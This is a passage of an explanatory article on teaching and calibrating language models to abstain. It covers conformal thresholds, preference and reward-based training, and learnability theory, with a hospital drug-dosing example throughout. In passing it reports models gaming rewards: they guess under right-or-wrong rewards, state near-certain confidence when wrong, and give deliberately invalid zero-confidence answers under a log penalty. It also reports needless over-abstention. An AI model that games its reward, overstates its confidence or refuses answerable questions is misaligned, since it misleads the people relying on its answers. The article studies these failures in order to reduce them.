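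### Free text: somebody has to judge the answers

When the nurse asks for a dose and the model writes a paragraph, there is no list of wrong options, so a person or an automated system has to judge whether each answer is acceptable. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) presents a calibration method for this case, which later work has built on.

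Their method asks Gemini Pro each calibration question once for a default answer, and ten more times with some randomness. The score is the number of extra answers that mean the same as the default one, as judged by the model itself. The method then compares the default answer with a reference answer. If E is the number of calibration questions on which the model would show a wrong answer at a given threshold, the method chooses the lowest threshold for which

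(E + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit. With 99 questions and a 5% limit, up to four wrong answers may get through. With a 1% limit none may.

This formula allows a 1% limit after only 99 labelled answers, instead of 299, because its guarantee is weaker in two ways. First, the limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a hospital with an unlucky set could end up above it. For 95% confidence, the hospital again needs at least 299 questions. Second, the limit applies to wrong shown answers as a share of all questions, not as a share of shown answers. In the earlier invented example, the hospital showed 60 of 100 drafts and 3 were wrong, so this measure is 3%, while the selective risk is 5%. If the hospital had shown only 10 drafts and 3 were wrong, the measure would still be 3%, but 30% of the answers that nurses saw would be wrong.

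Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues chose this measure because it can only fall as the threshold rises, which lets them search through thresholds without correcting for each one. Selective risk, the error rate among the remaining answers, can also rise if a stricter threshold mostly removes right answers.

On Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have been somewhere, the researchers set a 10% limit on the error rate. With 3,200 calibration questions and a version of their score, the model made 8.2% errors and abstained on 11.7% of questions. With the probability of the answer as the score, it made 8.4% errors but abstained on 21.9%. Smaller calibration sets also led to more abstention. With the researchers' score, the model abstained on 49.5% of questions after calibration on 15 examples and on 14.9% after 100. One of the variants meant to hold with 95% confidence averaged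 11.4% errors with 300 calibration questions, which seems inconsistent with a 10% limit.

These error rates also depend on how well a program can compare an answer with its reference. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked this by hand on 100 answers from each dataset. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, counting shared words made no mistakes. On Temporal Sequences it made 13, and a language model that rated similarity made 4. The researchers therefore calculated that the true error rate on Temporal Sequences could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one, in expectation. That margin is too wide for a hospital with a limit of 1%, so the pharmacist would have to read the answers.

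When the model changes, an exam's answer key still works, and a computer can repeat the calibration overnight. For free-text answers, somebody has to judge a new sample from the new model, because labels on the old model's answers don't measure the new model's error rate.

### Learning the threshold from users

A hospital could also start without a calibration set and adjust the threshold as nurses mark answers with a thumbs up or down. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method for this called ExAUL. It gives each of 1,000 possible thresholds a weight and picks one at random for each question, in proportion to the weights. It lowers the weights of thresholds that would have led to wrong answers or unnecessary abstentions.

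One label provides information about many thresholds. If an answer with a confidence score of 0.7 gets a thumbs down, the method can lower the weight of every threshold up to 0.7, because the model would have shown the answer at any of them. If the model abstains, it would also have abstained at every threshold above the score, but nobody finds out whether the withheld answer was right.

The guarantee limits the number of wrong answers beyond the permitted share of those shown. Averaged over all questions so far, this excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of questions. The guarantee holds even if the questions change over time or somebody picks them to cause errors. But with 1,000 thresholds and 95% confidence, the bound still permits an excess of about 7.5 percentage points after 30,000 questions. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 1.7 million questions.

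In practice the method did much better than its bound. In a simulated conversation with a limit of 10%, GPT-5.4's selective risk fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19% without abstention. Language models played the users in this simulation. In the tests on standard question sets, GPT-5.4-nano supplied the marks. It could see the reference answers, and it agreed with human annotators on about 92% of a sample. A nurse has no reference answer, and so may well give a thumbs up to a plausible but wrong gentamicin dose.

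Learning from users also exposes them to errors. By the time ExAUL learns from a wrong dose, the nurse has already seen it and the patient may have received it. This may be acceptable for trivia, but for drug doses the hospital would do better to have a pharmacist grade a calibration set of drafts before any nurse sees them.

### When new cases differ from the calibration set

All methods that use a calibration set assume that future questions resemble the ones in it. The weakest version of this assumption is called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint probability. A calibration set drawn at random from the hospital's own questions satisfies it on the day of sampling, but a set of exam questions probably doesn't.

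Kumar and colleagues tested the assumption by calibrating on one subject and applying the cutoff to another. With a cutoff from high school computer science, prediction sets for business ethics contained the correct option only about 83% of the time, instead of 90%. The drop was smaller between related subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

Moving to harder questions in the same field can do far more damage. In the system that Wang and colleagues studied, 13.4% of unanimous answers were wrong on MedQA, which contains licensing exam questions, and 79.0% were wrong on MedXpertQA, which contains expert-level ones. A hospital that had checked the rule "show every unanimous answer" only on licensing exams would have had no warning. Mixing easier and harder questions in one calibration set may not help either. When the researchers pooled MedQA with medical questions from another benchmark,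 MMLU-Pro, no threshold passed at any error limit they tried. They recommend calibrating each deployment on its own cases and recalibrating when those cases change.

Even when the overall limit holds, a minority who ask specialist questions may get much worse answers. Lee and colleagues mixed questions from TriviaQA with harder ones from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. With 20% hard questions and a limit of 10%, GPT-5.4's overall selective risk was 7.0%. Across the mixtures they tested, though, the risk was roughly 16% to 21% on hard questions and 5% to 7% on easy ones. With 80% hard questions, the overall risk was 13.8% even after 60,000 questions.

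Suppose that 90% of the hospital's shown answers concern routine matters, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% concern patients with kidney failure, with an error rate of 5.5%. The overall error rate is 1%. If the hospital opens a kidney unit and the share of answers about kidney failure grows to 30%, the overall rate doubles to 2%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

To promise an error rate below 1% for kidney patients specifically, the hospital needs 299 error-free answers about kidney patients. For ten such groups it needs 2,990, or 5,280 if it wants 95% confidence that all ten promises hold at once. Answers to rare questions take time to collect. If the model shows two answers a day about gentamicin in kidney failure, collecting 299 takes five months, and the hospital has to start again if it replaces the model before then.

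## How are language models trained to abstain?

A hospital that can retrain its model can teach it to write "I don't know" where it would otherwise name a wrong dose, without relying on a separate selector. Training methods differ in how they determine whether the model should learn to answer or abstain on each training question, and in whether the model also learns from the bad answers.

### Imitating "I don't know"

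Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given responses, so the simplest way to teach abstention is to include responses that abstain. An early example is *R-Tuning* (2023), which used models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The model answers training questions that have reference answers, and a program checks which ones it gets right. One version, R-Tuning-R, then trains the model to give a reply such as "I do not know the answer" to the questions it got wrong. The main version keeps the reference answer as the target for every question and adds a statement that the model is sure or unsure.

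Suppose a model is asked which class of antibiotics gentamicin belongs to, and it writes "macrolides" when the reference answer is "aminoglycosides". R-Tuning-R would train the model to say that it doesn't know. The main version would train it to write "aminoglycosides" and add that it is unsure. The negative label on "macrolides" determines the training target, but neither version trains on the word itself.

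Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, made the abstention rate adjustable after training. They started every training response with a special token that marked it as a refusal or an answer. The trained model assigns the refusal token a probability before it writes anything else, and it refuses whenever that probability is above a threshold the developer chooses. A hospital could therefore use the same model with a low threshold on the wards, where it would refuse more often, and a high one in a quiz for students. They also trained a version with five refusal tokens for different kinds of question, such as incomplete or unsafe ones, so that a developer could adjust the refusal rate for each kind separately.

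This experiment labelled questions rather than answers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline, and about 1,000 contrast examples, which are similar requests that it should answer. For "How much gentamicin should I give?", a contrast example would add the patient's weight, kidney function and blood levels. When the training data included contrast examples, the model with refusal tokens achieved a better trade-off between correct and needless refusals than the model without those tokens. But these labels don't show which questions the model would get wrong even when the question includes all the necessary information.

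### The DPO loss

SFT only shows a model what to write. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses a response that the model should avoid. For one preference pair, the loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

- **x, y⁺ and y⁻** are the prompt, the preferred response and the dispreferred response.
- **π(y|x)** is the probability that the model in training gives to a response. **π_ref(y|x)** is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, saved before this training began. The logarithm of their ratio is positive if training has made the response more likely, and negative if it has made the response less likely.
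- **β** sets the scale. With a larger β, a smaller change in probability is enough to bring the loss down.
- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is close to zero when this number is close to 1.

In the earlier pair, the preferred response asks for the missing kidney function and the dispreferred one gives the standard dose. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the dispreferred one, with β = 0.1, the difference becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. The loss would also fall if both responses became less likely, as long as the probability of the dispreferred one fell by a larger factor.

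This formula has no term for abstention, so a model trained with DPO learns to abstain only if the preference pairs include abstentions. What it learns depends on which of those pairs have the abstention as the preferred response.

### Building pairs from the model's own answers

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, built preference pairs automatically, ranking a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer. They sampled several answers to each question and used the number of correct ones to choose which two responses to pair. Arithmetic suits this method because a calculator can supply the reference answers. The examples in this table are invented and use four samples per question.

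| Question | Sampled answers | Preferred response | Dispreferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 + 31 | 77, 77, 77, 77 | "77" | "I don't know" |
| 38 × 24 | 912, 892, 912, 902 | "912" | "892" |
| 7,583 × 9,641 | 73,107,603; 72,907,703; 73,117,703; 71,107,703 | "I don't know" | "72,907,703" |

The model always gets 46 + 31 right, so an answer is better than a refusal. It sometimes gets 38 × 24 right, so the pair ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. It never gets the last product (73,107,703) right, so a refusal is better than any of its answers. If the samples contain no refusal, the method picks one of 50 that ChatGPT wrote.

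Only pairs like the one for 46 + 31 have a refusal as the dispreferred response. Without them, a model could fit all the training data by ranking "I don't know" above every answer, and it would then refuse every question.

The method doesn't account for the size of the penalty for an error. A model that gets 38 × 24 right in one of four samples is not trained to refuse it. If an error loses 9 points, Chow's rule requires abstaining whenever the model has less than a 90% chance of being right. A hospital with that penalty would also need preference pairs that rank a refusal above an answer for questions the model only sometimes gets right.

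Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on these pairs instead of using DPO. The reward model gives each response a score r and was trained with the loss −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻). They then used reinforcement learning to train Llama 2-Chat 7B, Meta's open-weight model, to write responses with high scores. They also included school mathematics word problems from GSM8K, without using the reference answers. For these, they labelled an answer as preferred to a refusal if more than half of the samples agreed, and as dispreferred if fewer than half did.

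The coverage and selective risk below follow from the accuracy and refusal figures that Xu and colleagues report.

| Training | Arithmetic: coverage | Arithmetic: selective risk | Word problems: coverage | Word problems: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 62% | 98% | 75% |
| None, but with a cautious system prompt | 55% | 56% | 46% | 77% |
| SFT on the preferred responses | 90% | 42% | 20% | 77% |
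| Reinforcement learning, reward of 1 (right), 0 (refusal) or −1 (wrong) | 60% | 54% | 49% | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning from the preference pairs | 44% | 27% | 57% | 70% |

On arithmetic, training on preference pairs reduced selective risk the most, but SFT produced more correct answers because the model also imitated correct sums. Out of 100 questions, the SFT model got 52 right and 38 wrong, while the model trained on pairs got 32 right and 12 wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1 point, the SFT model scores about 14 and the model trained on pairs scores about 20. If an error loses only half a point, the SFT model scores higher.

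On word problems, the SFT model refused four questions out of five and still got 77% of the rest wrong. It had learned to refuse more often, but not which questions to refuse. The comparison with the model trained on preference pairs is unfair to the SFT model, because only the preference training included word problems. Even with that advantage, the preference-trained model got 70% of its answers wrong.

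### Which dispreferred responses teach the most

A dispreferred response contributes little to training once the model ranks it far below the preferred one. If z is the difference inside σ in the DPO loss, the steepness of the loss with respect to z is σ(−z), which falls from 0.5 for a new pair, where z = 0, to about 0.05 when z reaches 3.

Hard Preference Sampling (*HPS*; Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) favours "hard" dispreferred responses, which score almost as high as the preferred one. For each prompt, it samples one dispreferred response with probability proportional to e^(γr), where r is the response's score from a reward model and γ controls how strongly the method favours high scores.

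Suppose a nurse asks what dose of a drug to give a patient whose kidneys are failing, and there are three dispreferred responses. The usual dose for healthy kidneys scores 2, a tenfold overdose scores 1 and a paragraph about another drug scores 0. With γ = 1, the method picks them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. In the experiments, γ rose from −5 to 5 during training, so training used mostly easy responses at first and mostly hard ones at the end.

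On HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harm, this sampling raised the average margin between preferred and dispreferred responses from 0.35 with ordinary DPO to 2.72. But the margin is the log-ratio difference that DPO is trained to increase, so a larger margin doesn't necessarily mean better responses. In a study with 20 human raters and 30 questions, the average quality score was 3.93 out of 5 with HPS and 3.82 with DPO. These experiments didn't measure abstention. If the approach carries over, the most useful negative labels for the hospital would be on doses that only a pharmacist would recognize as wrong, which are also the doses a non-expert is most likely to mislabel.

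### Why right-or-wrong rewards teach guessing

Many developers now train models with verifiable rewards, especially on mathematics and programming. The model answers a question, and a program compares the answer with a reference. In the basic version, known as RLVR, a right answer earns 1 and any other response, including "I don't know", earns 0.

This reward favours guessing, as does a benchmark with no penalty for mistakes. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response to it, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the remaining 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets 3 right and scores 73, despite giving 27 wrong answers. Reinforcement learning with this reward would favour the second model's behaviour.

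Guessing does more harm when models have many gaps in their knowledge, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, in which a model learns the patterns of a large body of text, leads to errors even when the text contains none. In their analysis, the rate at which a pretrained model writes errors is at least roughly twice its error rate when telling valid statements from errors. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help to classify a new one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

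Luo and colleagues measured how a right-or-wrong reward affects the confidence a model states. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. In a comparison that controlled for differences in accuracy, the model stated an average confidence of 100% when it was right and 98% when it was wrong.

### Rewards that depend on confidence

One solution is to have the model write a confidence s, between 0 and 1, after each answer, and to make the reward depend on it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues introduced a reward of this kind, called RLCR:

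reward = correct − (s − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 90%, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 50%, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25.

The model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns only 0.20. Stating the true probability p earns p² on average, so the model also earns more by getting more answers right.

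The squared penalty also removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this penalty can't exceed 1, whereas a logarithmic penalty has no limit. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt scores 0.09 on average with the squared penalty and −0.31 with a natural-logarithm penalty. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0 under either, so it beats the honest attempt only under the logarithmic penalty. In the researchers' toy prediction task, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but had 0% accuracy. With the squared penalty, accuracy was 34.4%.

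RLCR rewards accurate probabilities, but selective prediction mainly needs right answers to rank above wrong ones. The method that Luo and colleagues developed, RLSR, therefore bases its reward on the AURC. It pools N answers and sorts them from least to most confident. The answer in position r gets the weight

1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1).

A right answer earns its weight, and a wrong answer loses it.

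With five answers, the weights from most to least confident are 2.28, 1.28, 0.78, 0.45 and 0.20. In the earlier AURC example, the answers in that order were right, right, wrong, right and wrong, so their rewards would be +2.28, +1.28, −0.78, +0.45 and −0.20. Adding the weights of the two wrong answers and dividing by five gives 0.20, the AURC calculated earlier. If the model lowered its confidence in the third answer so that it fell to fourth place, that answer's reward would be −0.45 instead of −0.78.

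Unlike a preference pair, the pool contains answers to many different questions, so the model learns which questions to be more confident about.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotPotQA and tested on questions of the same kind. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | AURC | Accuracy on the most confident 10% | Calibration error |
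|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.60 | 46.0% | 0.57 |
| RLVR | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.56 |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − s)² | −s² | 0.51 | 53.5% | 0.05 |
| RLSR | + weight | − weight | 0.44 | 66.0% | 0.24 |

RLCR produced by far the best-calibrated confidence, but RLSR separated right answers from wrong ones better. In the comparison that controlled for accuracy, average confidence after RLCR was 45% for right answers and 39% for wrong ones, compared with 89% and 52% after RLSR. RLSR's advantage was smaller on six datasets of other kinds, where the AURC was 0.44 without training, 0.46 with RLCR and 0.41 with RLSR.

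Luo and colleagues also tested these models on the MedQA medical exam questions, with a target accuracy of 75%. They chose each model's threshold on one set of questions and applied it to another. The RLVR model did not reach the target at any threshold. The RLCR model answered 1.4% of the test questions and got 13 of 18 right (72.2%), while the RLSR model answered 3.0% and got 30 of 38 right (78.9%). These are too few answers to show that either model would reliably meet the target. A hospital using the RLSR model would also have to send 97% of its questions to the pharmacist. The models in this experiment had 7 billion parameters and no medical training, so a stronger one could probably answer more.

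### Rewarding the abstention itself

RLCR and RLSR train a confidence score, but the developer still has to apply a threshold to it. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) instead reward a model for abstaining and for explaining what information is missing. Each question in their training data is labelled answerable or unanswerable.

| Response | Reward if the question is answerable | Reward if it is unanswerable |
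|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

If the nurse leaves out the kidney function, the model earns 1 point for abstaining and asking about it, 0.3 for abstaining and asking about something irrelevant, and 0 for giving a dose. A response in the required format earns another point.

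Under these rewards, a model should abstain only when the question is likely enough to be unanswerable. Let u be the probability that it is unanswerable, and suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly if it isn't. Answering earns 0.5(1 − u) on average and abstaining with the right explanation earns u − (1 − u), so abstaining earns more only when u is above 60%. If the model is certain that the question is answerable, it should always guess, since even a wrong answer earns more than "I don't know". The method therefore trains a model to detect missing information, but discourages it from abstaining when the information is complete and its own knowledge is poor.

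The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, first with SFT on 4,600 examples and then with these rewards. On their test set, the model abstained on 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, compared with 52.2% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It gave the right explanation for 55.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and over-abstention rose from 18.8% to 20.4%.

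Learning to abstain still made the model do worse on answerable questions. A version trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5% accuracy on answerable ones, about 10 points higher than the model trained with them, and hardly ever abstained needlessly. But it abstained on only 4.4% of the unanswerable questions.

The penalty for needless abstention has the same purpose as the pairs in which a refusal is dispreferred. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty, over-abstention rose from 20.4% to 36.2% and accuracy fell to 46.1%. The model also abstained on 82.4% of the unanswerable questions, up from 68.1%.

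### Do models follow a scoring rule in the prompt?

The penalty for errors may differ between hospital wards, so it would help if a model could read the penalty in its instructions and adjust. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence threshold in the prompt for this purpose. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested a later version of their rule, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. The model should still answer only when its chance of being right is above t.

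The main experiment used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of factual questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had little effect, lowering abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it. Some models answered questions at a high threshold that they had declined at a lower one.

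The models might have been following the rule with poor estimates of their own accuracy. To test this, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was right and asked them whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.04. Larger models may do better. In tests by Kalai and colleagues that Moon cites, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

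Training on stated thresholds helped only partly. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold, but only 17% at a more lenient 30% threshold that was absent from the training data. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered at the 75% threshold from about 5% to 93%.

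Applying the threshold outside the model worked more predictably. Moon asked the 12 models whether their answers were correct and used graded answers to convert the replies into probabilities, which a program then compared with the threshold. Coverage was 46% at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The graded answers must come from questions similar to those the model will face. When the probabilities were calibrated on TriviaQA and the threshold was 75%, the models scored worse on PopQA, which includes less well-known facts, than if they had always abstained. For a hospital with different penalties on different wards, a threshold in the software is therefore safer than one in the prompt, but a pharmacist still has to grade some answers.

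### Where the negative labels come from

In reinforcement learning, the model's own errors serve as the negative examples, and one reference answer can be used to label many of them. Each training step of RLSR samples 32 answers to each of 48 questions, so 48 reference answers can label 1,536 responses. The same reference answers can also label the new errors the model makes as it changes. A hospital could train a model this way on medical exam questions without asking a pharmacist to read any responses, although experts had to write the answer key.

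Free-text answers, such as a paragraph of dosing advice, again need a judge. Luo and colleagues exclude such responses from the current scope of RLSR. Abstain-R1 needs a judge even though its training data include a reference explanation for every unanswerable question, because a request for a missing kidney value can be worded in many ways. Liang and colleagues used a strict judge model with 3 billion parameters to make it harder for the model in training to earn rewards for bad explanations. If a lenient judge rewarded a plausible but wrong dose, training would make such doses more common.

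Agreement among a model's own answers is a weak substitute for a judge. Xu and colleagues tested how often a reward model picked the better response in pairs from the GSM8K word problems. It did so 51.6% of the time after training on general helpfulness data, and 53.4% after they added pairs based on agreement. The figure rose to 67.1% when they also added arithmetic pairs that a calculator had checked.

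## Can a model learn when to abstain from correct answers alone?

Hospitals have far more correct answers on file than labelled errors, since dosing guidelines, textbooks and approved prescriptions all give acceptable doses without anyone having to mark wrong ones. A cautious learner can avoid errors with correct examples alone, although it may decline many questions it could have answered. A theorem from 2025 that seems to rule out learning when to abstain in this way concerns a harder task than abstaining.

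### Identifying a set from its members

The theorem builds on a problem that Mark Gold posed in 1967 about learning a language from examples. A "language" is any set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences or all true statements about gentamicin. The learner has a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidate sets, one of which is the true set. An opponent shows the learner members of the true set one at a time, in any order it chooses and with repeats allowed, but must eventually show every member. After each item the learner guesses which candidate is the true set, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

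Gold proved that for some lists no learner can be sure of success. Suppose the true set is either {1, 2, …, n} for some n or all the positive integers. The opponent shows 1 over and over. If this went on forever, the true set would be {1}, so a successful learner must eventually guess {1}. The opponent then repeats 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then 3, and so on. Over the whole infinite sequence, the opponent shows every positive integer, so the true set is all of them, but the learner guesses a finite set infinitely many times.

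In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a list of candidates allows success exactly when every candidate has a "tell-tale", a finite group of its members that no smaller candidate inside it contains. The set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} has the tell-tale {5}, because any candidate that contains 5 also contains 1 to 4. The set of all positive integers has none, because the smaller candidate {1, …, m} contains every finite group of numbers whose largest member is m.

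### Why detecting errors is as hard as identifying the true set

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, turned Gold's problem into a game about detecting errors. The true set is now the set of all correct statements, and a second set contains everything the model can output. The detector receives correct statements one at a time and can check whether any statement is in the second set. After each example, it must output whether everything in the second set is correct. It succeeds if its answers are eventually always right, for any candidate true set, any set of model outputs and any order of examples the opponent chooses.

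They prove that such a detector exists exactly when a learner could identify the true set. One direction is simple because a learner that has identified the true set can check more of the model's outputs against it at each step, and will eventually find any wrong output.

For the other direction, suppose a working detector exists. A learner can identify the true set by running the detector on each candidate as if it were a model's output. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that is missing any correct statement, and the detector eventually flags every candidate that contains an incorrect one. Once enough examples have appeared, the first candidate on the list to pass both checks is the true set.

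In the integer example, suppose the model can output every positive integer. It makes no errors if all positive integers are correct, but it makes errors if the true set stops at some n. The opponent shows only 1 until the detector reports errors, which it must eventually do because the true set could be {1}. The opponent then does the same with 2, 3 and every later number. The true set is therefore all the positive integers, so the model makes no errors, yet the detector reports errors infinitely often.

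Now suppose somebody labels 8 as incorrect. Since the model can output 8, this label shows that the model makes errors. Correct examples alone could never have shown this, just as a record of doses that patients tolerated doesn't show where the toxic doses begin.

Karbasi and colleagues also prove that detection is possible for every countable list of candidates (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) if the opponent shows every statement, labelled correct or incorrect. Their detector reports errors as soon as a statement labelled incorrect appears among the model's outputs, and none before then.

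This detector doesn't use the correct examples or generalize from the incorrect ones. It works only because every incorrect statement is eventually labelled, and no pharmacist could label them all. If the model's only wrong dose is the millionth statement to be labelled, the detector passes the model until that label arrives. The paper leaves open how many labelled errors a practical detector would need.

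Karbasi and colleagues conclude that detection requires negative examples, but their theorem shows this only for lists that fail Angluin's condition. Many infinite lists fail it, but every finite list meets it, so if a hospital knew that its correct doses followed one of twenty protocols, correct examples would eventually be enough.

### Why producing a correct answer can be easier

A model can write correct statements without being able to recognize all the incorrect ones. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) changed Gold's game so that the learner has to produce a new member of the true set instead of identifying the set. They proved that, for every countable list of infinite sets, some algorithm eventually produces only correct new members.

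Suppose the true set is either all the integers from some unknown starting point upwards or all the integers. No learner can be sure of identifying it, for the same reason as before. But once the learner has seen 5, it can safely output 6, 7, 8 and so on, because every candidate set that contains 5 also contains them.

With other lists, no new number is certain to be correct. Suppose the true set is an arithmetic progression, such as 10, 20, 30 and so on, plus a finite number of unrelated integers. All the examples so far might be unrelated integers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's solution is to add the difference between the two largest examples to the largest one. If the unrelated integers are 7 and 23 and the learner has seen 7, 10, 20, 23 and 30, it outputs 37, which is wrong. After it sees 40, it outputs 50, which is right. Its errors eventually stop, but the learner cannot tell when.

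Their general method discards every candidate that is missing any of the examples. After t examples, it looks among the first t candidates on the list for surviving ones that are subsets of every surviving candidate before them, and generates from the last of these. The true set eventually passes this test and keeps passing it, because the examples rule out every earlier candidate that doesn't contain it. Any later candidate that also passes is a subset of the true set, so all its members are correct.

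*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of the problem in which each question may have many correct answers. As a made-up example, suppose a hospital's correct dosing intervals follow one of two protocols. For a certain patient, protocol A accepts 24 or 36 hours, and protocol B accepts 36 or 48. A model that doesn't know which protocol is right can safely answer "36 hours", since both accept it. But a separate selector has to judge whatever draft it gets, and if that draft is "24 hours", it can't tell whether the answer is wrong.

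Often no single answer satisfies every remaining rule, so Joshi and colleagues' method gives each candidate rule an initial weight of 1.

1. Give the answer with the most total weight behind it, counting the rules that accept it.
2. Look at one correct answer to the same question. Nobody tells the learner whether its own answer was also correct.
3. Drop every rule that rejects the correct answer shown. Double the weight of every remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.

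The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so doubling adds no more weight than the learner removes by dropping rules. The total weight therefore never exceeds its starting value, N, the number of rules. The true rule's weight doubles with every mistake but can't exceed the total, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes. With 1,024 candidate rules, that is at most 10 mistakes, no matter how many questions follow.

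*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) links this result to Gold's game. They point out that a guarantee of eventual correctness would allow a generator to make a million errors first. They show that, for a finite list of N sets, a generator can also keep its total mistakes to at most log₂ N.

Ordinary SFT may not achieve anything similar. The principle behind SFT is to choose the model under which the correct examples are most likely, and Joshi and colleagues show that this can fail even with two candidate rules. Suppose one rule accepts only 0 as the answer to every question, while the other accepts both 0 and 1. If the first rule is true, the examples contain only 0s, and both rules fit them. A model can fit these examples perfectly and still answer 1 to a new question. The weighted learner would answer 0, which both rules accept. However, a direct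 implementation stores a weight for every rule, and a large neural network can represent too many rules for this to be possible.

### Judging one answer instead of all of them

The impossibility theorem is about judging everything a model can output, whereas a reject option only has to judge one draft at a time and may withhold a correct one.

One possible selector shows a draft only if the correct examples so far prove that it is right. In the first integer example, once this selector has seen 7, it shows any number up to 7 and withholds 8. It never shows a wrong number. If 8 is correct, the opponent must eventually present it, and the selector shows it from then on. Its decision about each number is therefore eventually right, although it never determines whether the model makes any errors. The same reasoning applies to every list of candidates, including those for which detection is impossible.

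The theorem shows that, for many lists, correct examples are not enough to determine whether a model is free of errors, but it doesn't establish that a reject option needs negative labels. The detector that uses labelled errors accepts a statement until somebody labels it wrong, so with limited examples it lets errors through. The selector described here withholds a statement until the examples prove it right, so with limited examples it abstains too often. For gentamicin doses, abstaining too often is usually less harmful than letting errors through.

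Two of the theorem's other simplifications probably matter little. First, the opponent controls the order of the examples, but Karbasi and colleagues state that their results also hold for examples drawn at random. Random examples could show that numbers above 7 are rare among correct answers, but a rare answer can still be correct. Second, the game has no prompts. Karbasi and colleagues expect their results to extend to prompts but leave this for later work. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a version of their own result with prompts.

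Assuming unlimited time departs further from practice. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidates, all strings and all strings of even length. A learner can guess the even-length strings until it sees a string of odd length, then switch to all strings, and it will eventually be right. But no fixed number of examples guarantees this, since the first odd-length string may come later. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) makes a similar point about generation, where many sets may still fit the examples after any finite number of rounds. A hospital using a learner that is only guaranteed to be right eventually wouldn't know when it was safe to start relying on it.

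The theorem also treats a single wrong output as failure, whereas a hospital may tolerate an error rate of 1%. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could learn to flag only models whose error rate exceeds some limit. In practice, the hospital can check whether a model meets its limit with the 299 graded answers described earlier.

### The coverage that a cautious learner gives up

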